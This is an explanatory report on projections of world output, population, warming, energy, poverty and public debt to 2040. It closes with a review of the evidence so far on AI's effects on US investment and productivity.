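Liu and McKibbin collected long-term projections from banks, governments, universities and international bodies. The table shows the range of their forecasts for output per person, mostly for 2025 to 2050. The last column applies the lowest and highest rates to the 15 years up to 2040.

| | Lowest, % a year | Average, % a year | Highest, % a year | Output per person in 2040 (2025 = 1) |
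|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.04 | 1.87 | 2.88 | 1.17–1.53 |
| Advanced economies | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 1.14–1.29 |
| United States | 0.89 | 1.46 | 2.10 | 1.14–1.37 |
| China | 1.41 | 3.40 | 6.08 | 1.23–2.42 |
| India | 1.42 | 4.29 | 7.04 | 1.24–2.77 |
| Africa (definitions vary) | 0.68 | 1.94 | 5.20 | 1.11–2.14 |

With population growth of 0.7% a year, the average of the sixteen world forecasts puts GWP in 2040 at 1.47 times its 2025 level, the same as the OECD baseline. This agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Most of the studies use similar production functions and the same UN population figures, and some borrow from each other. The MIT projection takes its baseline from the OECD's 2023 scenarios, and the US energy and agriculture departments both rely on the consultancy Oxford Economics.

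Forecasters agree most closely about rich countries. These countries are already near the frontier, so assumptions about catch-up hardly affect the forecasts, and their populations are fairly easy to project over 15 years. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how fast the frontier advances.

Forecasts for poorer regions depend mainly on which countries are assumed to catch up. The lowest and highest forecasts for Africa are both for sub-Saharan Africa. Oxford Economics expects growth of 0.68% a year there, which would make people 11% richer by 2040, while the bank Goldman Sachs expects 5.2%, which would make them more than twice as rich. Goldman Sachs assumes that all countries converge on the frontier. In Liu and McKibbin's own model, only some of the developing countries in Asia catch up, because other regions have not done so in the past two decades. The model projects world growth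 of just 1.26% a year per person, which would put GWP in 2040 at about 1.34 times its 2025 level.

The historical record supports the more cautious assumption. Forecasters on average expect output per person in Latin America to grow by 1.9% a year, but it grew by only 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2019. For Mexico they expect 1.7%, more than five times the 0.3% recorded over the same period. A review cited by Liu and McKibbin finds a broad consensus that poor countries in general have not converged on rich ones. Liu and McKibbin also give examples of gaps that may never close. Japanese farming, for instance, is about a quarter as productive as American farming, probably because land is scarce, since Japanese farmers already use advanced machinery.

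Currency conversion exaggerates some of the differences too. The two fastest forecasts for India come from the French research centre CEPII (7.0%) and Goldman Sachs (6.2%). Both use market exchange rates and assume that the currencies of catching-up countries will gain value, so part of the growth they forecast comes from a stronger rupee rather than more goods and services. The highest forecast for sub-Saharan Africa has the same problem.

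### Official projections for the United States

The regular outlooks of the IMF and the World Bank stop within about five years, so they offer little guidance on 2040. The World Bank also has a long-term growth model, but economists apply it to one country at a time. The most detailed official source for the frontier economy is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress. CBO (2025) describes a method close to the OECD's, which calculates potential output from the labour force, the services of the capital stock and TFP.

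CBO (2026) projects that US potential output will grow 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. If growth then averages 1.7% from 2037 to 2040, potential output in 2040 will be about 1.32 times its 2025 level. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower government debt, actual growth will fall from 2.4% in 2026 to 1.5% three decades later.

CBO has been somewhat more optimistic about the United States than the OECD has. In the 2023 projections that Liu and McKibbin compare, CBO expected annual growth per person to average 1.4% up to 2050, and the OECD expected 1.1%. After 15 years that gap amounts to about 4.5% of income, which is minor for the world economy in 2040 but would matter a good deal to a government trying to stabilise its debts.

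### Will the frontier keep advancing?

The OECD bases its 1% rate of technical progress on the average growth of labour efficiency in advanced G20 economies over roughly the past 30 years, so its structural model depends on trend extrapolation for its most important assumption. Before 2019 the OECD assumed 1.5%. If that figure were right, world output in 2040 would be 5% to 8% larger, depending on how quickly investment responded.

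Recent US data fit the lower rate. In the OECD's production function, 1% growth in labour efficiency corresponds to 0.67% growth in TFP, and TFP in US private business has grown about 0.6% a year since 2003. Guillemette also finds slightly positive momentum in the United States, meaning that labour efficiency there has lately grown a little faster than 1%. But a rate that fits the past 30 years may not last, and one influential theory implies that it will fall.

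The economist Charles Jones developed this theory, semi-endogenous growth, in the 1990s. It treats new technology as the output of researchers, who find each further improvement harder than the last. Writing *A* for the level of technology and *S* for the number of researchers:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *S*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *θ* is a constant for how productive research is. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Kremer's model of ancient growth is roughly the case where *β* is zero, so that a larger population permanently raises the growth rate. If *β* is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. The growth rate can stay constant only if *S*^*λ* rises as fast as *A*^*β*, which gives:

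long-run growth rate of *A* = (*λ* / *β*) × growth rate of *S*

The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, so eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. If the population stops growing, technology eventually stops growing too. The model is called "semi-endogenous" because research produces growth inside the model, but population growth, which comes from outside it, sets the long-run rate.

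Jones's figures for the United States suggest that *λ* / *β* is around a third, because population growth of about 1% a year contributed about 0.3 percentage points to income growth. The table uses *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3, starts technology growth at 1% a year in 2025 and varies the growth in the number of researchers.

| Growth in researchers from 2025, % a year | Technology growth in 2040, % a year | Level of technology in 2040, compared with steady 1% growth | Long-run technology growth, % a year |
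|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | no change | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2% lower | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 3% lower | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 9% higher | 3.3 |

The theory predicts weak growth in the long run, but only a small effect by 2040. Even if the number of researchers began to shrink by 1% a year tomorrow, technology in 2040 would be only about 3% below the OECD's path, because ideas get harder to find gradually. Such a fall is unlikely, since China, India and the rich countries can all still move more people into research. Steady technology growth of 1% a year is therefore a defensible assumption for the next 15 years, but a much weaker one for 2100.

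Other economists reject the theory's long-run conclusion. In fully endogenous growth models, growth depends on the share of resources devoted to research, not the number of researchers, so a stable population can keep growing richer at a constant rate. In one version, a larger economy has more kinds of product, each with its own research team, so extra researchers spread out across products instead of speeding up progress on each one. This view fits the 150-year record of steady US growth quite well, but it fits the history of computer chips less well because the number of chip researchers soared.

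Liu and McKibbin mention another possible explanation for steady US growth, also from Jones. A new general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, may have arrived every few decades, just as the gains from the previous one were running out. If so, growth at the frontier will stay steady only if another such technology arrives, and AI is the obvious candidate.

In the semi-endogenous equation, AI that did research would count towards *S*. In the last row of the table, the effective number of researchers, human and artificial, grows by 10% a year. Technology growth then more than doubles by 2040 without superintelligence, although the level of technology is only 9% higher by then. The effective number of researchers could conceivably grow much faster than 10% a year, but the equation leaves out weak links such as slow experiments.

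Most of the projections that Liu and McKibbin survey leave out AI, because the modellers either finished before language models became widely useful or chose not to guess at breakthroughs. Liu and McKibbin add an illustrative scenario in which AI raises growth in US labour efficiency from 1.4% to 2% a year by 2030 and brings the same gain to every other region. In this scenario, US output per person grows by 1.8% a year up to 2050 instead of 1.4%, and the gains from AI more than offset the effect of ageing in the US and most of the world. CBO's 2026 baseline already includes faster productivity growth as more firms adopt generative AI, but CBO still expects US potential growth to slow in the 2030s.

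## Population, energy, climate and public debt in 2040

The OECD can project the workforce of 2040 because the people who will be in it are already alive. Other features of 2040 are predictable to the extent that they also depend on things that change slowly. Births add about 1.6% to the world's population each year and deaths remove about 0.7%, so even a sharp change in either takes decades to change the total much. Energy use can change faster because it depends on equipment that wears out, such as cars, which last around 15 years, and power stations, which last 30 or more. Public debt is much harder to predict, because a parliament can change taxes and spending in a single budget.

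### Population

The United Nations' population projections imply about 9.2 billion people in 2040, 11% more than in 2025. In the central projection (United Nations, 2024), world population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which republishes the UN's figures, shows the total passing 9 billion in 2037 and yearly growth slowing from 0.83% in 2026 to 0.5% by 2046.

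Everyone aged 15 or over in 2040 was already alive by the end of 2025, so demographers need to forecast births only for the youngest fifth of the 2040 population. If births are 10% lower than projected in every year until then, the total population will be about 2% lower, and the number of people aged 15 or over won't change.

UN demographers measure the uncertainty in their population projections by simulating thousands of possible paths for fertility and life expectancy in each country. Their 95% interval for world population in 2050 extends only about 3% either side of the central figure, and the interval for 2040 is narrower. They are much less sure about the later part of the century. The UN now puts the chance that population peaks this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade ago, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. Over the same decade, the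 UN cut its projection for 2100 by 700 million people, or 6%.

Some economists think the UN's population projection is still too high. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author at Northwestern University estimate that world fertility may have fallen to 2.2 children per woman or lower in 2026, around or below the replacement rate, at which each generation is as large as the one before. They expect population to peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news report 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). In their data, fertility is falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear signs of levelling off in any of them. But the UN's model allows for a partial recovery where fertility is already very low.

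This dispute matters much less for 2040 than for later years. A path that starts from today's population and levels off at 9.0 billion in 2056 reaches about 8.8 or 8.9 billion in 2040, 3% to 4% below the UN's figure. By 2056, the gap is more than 9%. The workers in 2040 would be the same people on either path. If output were also the same, output per person would be 3% to 4% higher on the lower path because there would be fewer children.

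The number of old people is even easier to project, because everyone aged 65 or over in 2040 was at least 50 in 2025. The US Census Bureau expects their number to rise from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion by 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026). There would be 1.23 billion of them in 2040 if the number grows by the same percentage each year, or 1.34 billion if it grows by the same amount. Their share of the population would rise from about 10% to between 13% and 15%, adding to pension costs and slowing workforce growth.

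Trends in the working-age population differ widely between regions. China had more than 25 million births in most years of the 1960s and early 1970s, and nearly all the survivors will be 65 or over by 2040. In recent years it has had fewer than 10 million births a year. Its population aged 15 to 64 will therefore fall by more than a tenth between 2025 and 2040. The European Union's working-age population is already shrinking, and its total population will peak in 2029, according to CNA's *EU population to peak in 2029 before long-term decline* (2026). India's working-age population will keep growing, and sub-Saharan Africa's will grow by almost half.

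Migration makes population projections less reliable for individual countries than for the world. It doesn't change the world total, but a war or a new visa law can change a country's population within months. A European finance ministry can therefore be fairly sure how many pensioners its country will have in 2040, but less sure how many workers will be paying for their pensions.

The move to cities is also gradual. Cities hold 45% of the world's people, more than double their share in 1950, according to the United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025). At the average pace of increase since 1950, their share would reach about 50% in 2040. It will probably be slightly lower, because the countries that industrialised early have few rural people left to move. These figures exclude towns, and older statistics that use each country's own definition of "urban" put the share well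 above half today.

### Warming around 2040

Warming by 2040 is nearly as predictable as population, for a similar reason. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the temperature depends on total emissions since industrialisation rather than the latest year's. Climate scientists estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. Emissions are now about 42 billion tonnes a year, including those from land clearing. The table shows how much warming carbon dioxide emissions from 2026 to 2040 would add on four paths.

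| Yearly emissions, 2026–2040 | Total emitted, billion tonnes | Warming added, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 1% a year | 680 | 0.31 |
| Stay constant | 630 | 0.28 |
| Fall steadily by half | 470 | 0.21 |
| Fall steadily to zero | 315 | 0.14 |

Even the first and last rows differ by less than 0.2°C, and nobody expects emissions to reach zero by 2040. Cleaner air narrows the gap further, because burning coal releases sulphate particles that reflect sunlight, so closing coal plants removes some cooling at first.

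Human activity had warmed the world by about 1.4°C by 2025, and the recent trend is about 0.27°C a decade. Extending that trend gives 1.8°C in 2040. Counting only the further warming from carbon dioxide, with emissions held constant, gives 1.7°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, compared five emission scenarios. Its best estimate of average warming over 2021–2040 was 1.5°C in four of them and 1.6°C in the highest. For 2041–2060, the estimates ranged from 1.6°C to 2.4°C.

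Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds matters more over this period than the choice of emission path. Within a typical scenario, the IPCC's range for average warming in 2021–2040 was 1.2°C to 1.8°C above pre-industrial levels. Natural variation, such as the warming of the Pacific during El Niño, can also change a single year's temperature by 0.1°C or 0.2°C.

Climate policy will affect warming mostly after 2040. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the latest outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. In the agency's most ambitious scenario, warming reaches 1.7°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, after decades of overshoot. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026), which summarises the IEA's press release, gives 2.5°C to 2.9°C under stated or current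 policies. Planners can largely ignore the choice of scenario for flood defences needed in 2040, but not for a sea wall meant to last until 2100.

AI could affect emissions both by using electricity and by enlarging the economy. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. In the model, with weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 if it affects growth about as much as earlier computing did. If it has the effect of an industrial revolution, growth in output per person rises to 4.1% a year by 2100 and AI adds 0.8°C. These figures allow for AI's help in cutting emissions. In the industrial-revolution case, AI would have to cut carbon emissions per unit of output by about 90% to cancel out its other effects.

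The model's baseline assumes weak climate policy. Its annual emissions reach 62 billion tonnes in 2100, whereas the IEA thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. Climate researchers disagree about how useful such high baselines are, but the extra emissions have little effect on warming by 2040 because they have little time to accumulate. If faster growth made emissions rise by 3% a year from now on, instead of staying constant, the extra carbon dioxide would add less than 0.1°C of warming by 2040.

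### Electricity and fossil fuels

The IEA publishes several scenarios every year, and its director, Fatih Birol, describes none of them as a forecast. As Evans explains, the current policies scenario includes only measures already in law or in force. The stated policies scenario adds firm plans that governments have not yet put into effect. The net-zero scenario works backwards from a temperature target. The 2026 edition also has an "additional response case", in which governments react to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz by moving away more quickly from imported fuel.

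Total electricity use is the easiest part of the energy system to project. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) estimates that the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects 30,700 TWh in 2027. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) projects growth of more than 3.5% a year for the rest of this decade. If use grew by 3.5% a year until 2040, it would reach about 48,000 TWh. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* describes slower growth, with use nearly doubling by 2050, which implies about 43,000 TWh in 2040. Electricity use would grow by 50% to 70% from 2025 to 2040 on these paths, at least as fast as the economy in the OECD's baseline.

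Air conditioning, industry and electric vehicles account for much of this growth, and AI adds to it. The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and would use 945 TWh by 2030. If their use kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 3,700 TWh in 2040, or 8% of the world's electricity. Ordinary AI adoption could raise world electricity use by several percent, and local use by much more where data centres cluster.

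Electricity's share of final energy, the energy that people and firms buy, changes more slowly. It is about 23% today and approaches 30% by 2035 under stated policies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. The same pace would take it to roughly a third by 2040. Raising the share requires replacing boilers, vehicles and furnaces, which people usually keep until they wear out.

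Fossil fuel use depends more on policy. Under stated policies, the world uses just over 101 million barrels of oil a day in 2035. In the additional response case, it uses 97 million in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, or about 93 million in 2040 if the fall is steady. Under current policies, demand keeps growing. In the 2025 edition of that scenario, it reached 113 million by 2050, or about 108 million in 2040 if it rises steadily from today's level of a little over 100 million. The Institute for Energy Research, an American group that favours free energy markets, considers the 2050 figure closer to other forecasts.

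The gap between 93 and 108 million barrels matters a lot to oil exporters, but neither figure is far from today's demand. Beer (2026) notes in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* that fossil fuel use falls only incrementally in four of the IEA's five pathways. The main scenarios also changed little between the 2025 and 2026 editions, despite the largest energy shock in history.

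The routes and ports that oil will pass through in 2040 are much harder to predict than total world demand for it. Headwaters Wire reports that if the threat to shipping lasts, the amount of oil that needs to pass through Hormuz could fall from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to under 2 million by 2035.

Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) compares energy projections from several organisations. In the projections, demand for coal, oil and gas generally declines in Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet Union. In Asia, Africa and the Middle East, coal use declines but oil and gas use grows in many scenarios.

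### Solar power, batteries and the experience curve

New technologies are harder to project because they grow quickly from a small base. Wind and solar supplied nearly 15% of the world's electricity in 2024. In the IEA's 2025 stated policies scenario, solar grows by 344% by 2035, wind by 178% and nuclear by 39%, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA*. Energy Market Price's *The era of electricity has begun* (2025) puts growth in electricity demand at about 40% over the same period. If solar and wind each started with about half of their combined share, together they would supply around 38% of electricity in 2035.

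Continuing at that pace would take wind and solar to nearly half of electricity by 2040. Resources for the Future expects slower growth, with their share passing half by 2050 in most of its scenarios. A straight line from 2024 to half in 2050 gives about 37% in 2040. Solar forecasts have often been too low, but each new panel adds less to a grid that already has plenty of solar power at noon.

The main reason to expect further growth is the experience curve. For many manufactured products, cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright noticed the pattern in aircraft factories in the 1930s. Writing *X* for everything produced so far and *r* for the fall in cost with each doubling:

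cost now / starting cost = (1 − *r*)^*n*, where *n* = log₂(*X* now / *X* at the start)

For solar panels, *r* has been around 20%. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 today would cost $80 after cumulative production doubled, $64 after a second doubling and $51 after a third.

The IEA's 344% rise in solar output multiplies it by 4.44. If few panels are retired before 2035, cumulative production grows by about the same factor, which is 2.15 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 38% (1 − 0.8^2.15). If solar output then grows by another half between 2035 and 2040, the total is 2.7 doublings and the cost falls by 46%. That fall to 2040 would be 36% if each doubling cut the cost by 15%, and 55% if each cut it by 25%.

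The curve relates cost to cumulative production, not to time. Cumulative production doubles in about three years when it grows by 25% a year, but takes about ten at 7%, so costs fall more slowly as an industry matures and its growth slows, even if *r* stays the same. The direction of causation is uncertain. Manufacturers learn by producing, but cheaper panels also increase sales, so the curve may overstate what a government gains by subsidising production.

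A solar farm's total cost falls more slowly than the cost of its panels, because land, labour and grid connections don't get cheaper as quickly. They make up a growing share of the total as panel prices fall. Faster economic growth could even raise the price of land and labour.

The price of battery packs has followed a similar curve, falling by about 90% since 2010 to an average of about $110 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025. If cumulative production grows eightfold by 2040 and each doubling cuts the price by 18%, it will fall to about $60. That would make solar power much cheaper to use in the evening. The eightfold growth is a guess, though, and a shortage of lithium or another metal could interrupt the trend for years.

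The share of electric cars on the road changes more slowly than their share of sales. They made up about a quarter of new car sales in 2025. If cars last 15 years, the cars on the road in 2040 will be those sold from 2026 onwards. If total sales are constant and the electric share of sales rises steadily to 60% in 2040, about 43% of those cars will be electric. If the share of sales stays at a quarter, a quarter of them will be. A ban on new petrol cars in 2039 would barely change the 2040 fleet. Oil demand responds slowly to changes in car sales because most cars on the road were bought years earlier.

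### Extreme poverty

The World Bank estimates that about 830 million people, a tenth of the world, live in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day at 2021 purchasing power. The Bank's researchers project that the number will fall to about 790 million by 2030 and then start to rise. That would reverse the trend since 1990. Over that period, growth in China, India and Indonesia lifted more than a billion people above the poverty line. Few extremely poor people remain in fast-growing countries, and most now live in places where incomes have barely grown.

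Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 580 million people in poverty, and its population is growing by about 2% a year. Projections usually assume that everyone's income in a country grows at the same rate, so that inequality stays constant. If, as a rough rule, the share of people in poverty falls by 1% for each 1% rise in average income, the number of poor people falls only when income per person grows faster than population.

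The average forecast for Africa in Liu and McKibbin's collection is 1.94% growth per person a year, almost exactly the break-even rate. At that pace, sub-Saharan Africa would still have about 590 million extremely poor people in 2040. It would have about 700 million at the region's lowest forecast of 0.68%, and about 370 million at the highest of 5.2%. If the number elsewhere halves to 125 million, the world total would be between 500 and 830 million.

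The upper half of that range seems more likely. Regional averages mask weak growth in countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Madagascar, where many of the poorest people live. Faster growth in rich countries would help only indirectly, through trade, aid and cheaper technology. Changes in definition can also alter the count as much as years of growth do. In 2025 the Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3, partly because of new price data, and the estimate for 2022 rose by 125 million people.

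### Public debt

Projections of public debt depend mainly on what modellers assume governments will do. In the OECD's long-run baseline, every country starts raising taxes or cutting spending in 2027, by enough to eventually stabilise its debt at its projected 2026 share of GDP. Guillemette includes this rule so that debt does not rise without limit in scenarios about growth. The rule is not evidence that governments will act this way, and few are doing so now.

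The IMF said in October 2025 that public debt worldwide would pass 100% of world GDP by 2029, up from about 95% in 2025. At that pace, it would reach nearly 115% in 2040. The US Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. The office bases its projections on current law, so it assumes temporary tax cuts will expire on schedule, although Congress often extends them.

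These projections can go wrong quickly. In 2020 alone, emergency spending and the fall in output raised world public debt by about 15 percentage points of GDP, almost as much as the IMF's trend would add by 2040. Another pandemic or a large war could do the same. Governments could also cut their debts faster than expected, through austerity or by letting inflation reduce the debts' real value. Faster growth would lower the debt ratio by raising GDP, unless governments spent the extra revenue or interest rates rose as well.

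### From most to least predictable

The table orders the features roughly by how confidently forecasters can project them to 2040. The ranges are judgements, based on the scenarios and calculations above, about plausible outcomes if the economy stays ordinary. They are not statistical intervals. The last column covers AI that spreads like earlier technologies, or growth a percentage point or two faster than in the baseline, but not explosive growth.

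| Feature | 2040 value | Plausible range | Effect of ordinary AI adoption or faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 or over | 7.2 billion | 7.1–7.3 billion | Almost none |
| Total population | 9.2 billion | 8.8–9.4 billion | Very small |
| Share aged 65 or over | 14% | 13–15% | Small, through longer lives |
| Share living in cities | 48% | 46–50% | Small increase |
| Warming since pre-industrial times | 1.7–1.8°C | 1.5–2.0°C | Less than 0.1°C |
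| Electricity use | 45,000 TWh | 42,000–48,000 TWh | Increase of several percent or more |
| Oil use, barrels a day | 100 million | 93–108 million | Growth raises it; cheaper batteries lower it |
| Electric share of cars on the road | 40% | 25–50% | Moderate increase |
| Wind and solar share of electricity | 45% | 35–50% | Uncertain: lower costs, but more demand to meet |
| Cost of solar panels, compared with 2025 | 45% lower | 35–55% lower | Moderate further fall |
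| People in extreme poverty | 750 million | 500–850 million | Large fall, if growth reaches the poorest countries |
| World public debt, share of GDP | 115% | 95–135% | Large fall, if governments save the extra revenue |

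## AI's measured effects on output so far, and projections built on them

By late 2026, AI had raised US output mainly by increasing demand, through spending on data centres and a rise in share prices. It had made workers only slightly more productive, if at all. Productivity matters more for output in 2040, because a spending boom raises output only while it lasts, and the chips companies buy in 2026 will be obsolete long before then. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has the best data and much of the investment.

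### The data centre boom

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 the data centre boom had made US GDP about 0.3% larger than it would otherwise have been. The estimate comes from FRB/US, a model of the economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting.

Spending on data centres has had a small effect on US GDP because most of the extra money goes abroad. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, which is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that extra spending buys imported equipment, which adds to output in the countries that make it. Rising share prices have added at least as much to US GDP as the data centres, because richer shareholders spend more. Together, the two have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

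The imported equipment does count towards GWP. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so extra spending equal to 1.3% of US GDP is roughly 0.3% of GWP. The net effect is probably smaller, because the boom has pushed up interest rates and discouraged other investment. Private investment outside computing and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of US GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

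These estimates measure only extra demand. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". The estimates may also be too low. Furman warns in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to show small responses to any change, partly because its parameters come from calmer times.

If the boom ended and AI companies' shares lost their gains, the model implies US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, instead expects spending to keep rising, to a total of $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or 3.6% of US GDP a year. That would be larger relative to the economy than the American booms in canals, railways or electrification. Investment on this scale is good evidence of what investors expect from AI, but they could be wrong.

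Even spending on AI is hard to measure. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no line for AI. Economists have to infer the spending from categories such as computers, which include ordinary office machines. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that demand from data centres has made memory chips more expensive, so some of the extra spending reflects higher prices rather than more chips.

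### Who uses AI, and how much

Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026). The best detail on companies comes from a survey of nearly 750 financial executives around the end of 2025, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Of their firms, 58% had invested in AI in 2025 and 85% expected to do so in 2026.

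The median firm planned to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026, or about $300 per employee for a firm of 118 people, the median size in the survey. Among the firms that had not invested in 2025, 42% thought the technology was too immature and 36% said their staff lacked the training.

Adoption figures measure how widely AI has spread but not how much work it does. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for one synonym a week counts the same as a programmer who uses AI for most of their coding. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all.

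At least half of the executives surveyed reported no productivity gain from AI in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the gain from each firm's answers about revenue and staffing, and found one at no more than a quarter of firms. The executives saw little effect on costs, so where AI raised profits it probably did so through extra sales. But profits are an unreliable guide to output. If competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, output can rise without profits rising, and a firm that uses AI to win customers from a rival earns more without adding to total output.

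### Productivity in firms

The same survey gives two different estimates of AI's effect on productivity. When asked directly, executives said that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% on average in 2025. Their answers on revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. For example, if AI raises a firm's revenue by 1% and reduces its staff by 0.4%, the implied gain is 1.4%.

Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the extra revenue arrives late. Executives expect an implied gain of 1.8% in 2026, the same as the gain they reported for 2025. The 2026 figure is a forecast, which is weaker evidence than a result, and executives who have just paid for AI have a reason to believe that it works.

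An implied gain of 0.6% would equal a third of a normal year's US productivity growth, which has averaged 1.8% over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). AI's true contribution is probably smaller, because some of the revenue was taken from competitors or came from higher prices.

In software development, AI tools have raised the output of individual tasks more than the output of finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) follows more than 100,000 developers through successive generations of AI tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. With interactive agents the total gain was 140%, and with autonomous agents it was 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

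*Queue & AI* (2026) offers an explanation. AI speeds up writing code, but someone still has to check the result, so work piles up at the checking stage. AI also makes task times less even. Most tasks get faster, but a few take much longer than before and hold up other work. Timing only the writing in an experiment would not capture either problem.

### Productivity in the national statistics

If AI were already raising national productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that can use it most. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compare US industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries, such as information and finance, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. But growth in both groups has been fairly steady, so there is no clear sign that AI has sped it up.

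Overall US productivity grew quickly in 2025, and economists disagree about why. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks a productivity boom has begun. His argument relies on the productivity J-curve. When a new technology arrives, firms spend time and money on training and reorganisation. Statisticians count much of this as a cost, so productivity at first looks worse than it is. Later, the reorganised firms produce more and measured productivity jumps.

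Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, although it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Carollo and colleagues judged in November 2026 that AI's effect on national productivity was still small and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI.

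The sceptics have the better case so far, because productivity growth picked up before most firms were using AI for much. But an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point could easily go unnoticed in the statistics. The blogger aleximas at first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains were not yet visible in national data, then changed that view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the figures. GDP also largely leaves out what people do with AI at home, and if AI makes a service cheaper, statisticians who estimate its output from revenue may underestimate it.

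Weak effects in 2026 are also compatible with very different futures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models one scenario in which AI makes GDP 1.6% higher by 2030 and another in which it makes GDP 32% higher. Almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

### The formula behind modest projections

Because the national data are so unclear, most forecasters build their estimates from individual tasks. They use a result from the economist Charles Hulten:

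gain in TFP ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Each task's share is its share of total costs. Suppose office cleaning accounts for 1% of all costs in the economy, and a new machine makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2%.

The best-known estimate of this kind is Daron Acemoglu's from 2024. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, sets out its inputs alongside those of later forecasts. Acemoglu starts from research that found AI could help with about 20% of the tasks in the US economy. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. On these, AI saves 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up about 57% of the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%:

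0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071

TFP is therefore 0.71% higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks reduces the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

The table shows how the result changes with the two inputs. It spreads the gain evenly over ten years.

| Share of tasks affected | 15% cost saving | 30% cost saving | 50% cost saving |
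|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 points a year | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

To double US TFP growth, which has recently been 0.6% a year, AI would have to affect 20% of tasks and save 30% of their cost, or affect 40% of tasks at Acemoglu's 15% saving. To double growth in output per hour, which has been 1.8% a year, AI would have to affect 40% of tasks and save 30% of their cost. Higher TFP encourages firms to invest, which eventually makes the gain in output per hour about one and a half times the gain in TFP, so TFP growth would need to rise by 1.2 percentage points.

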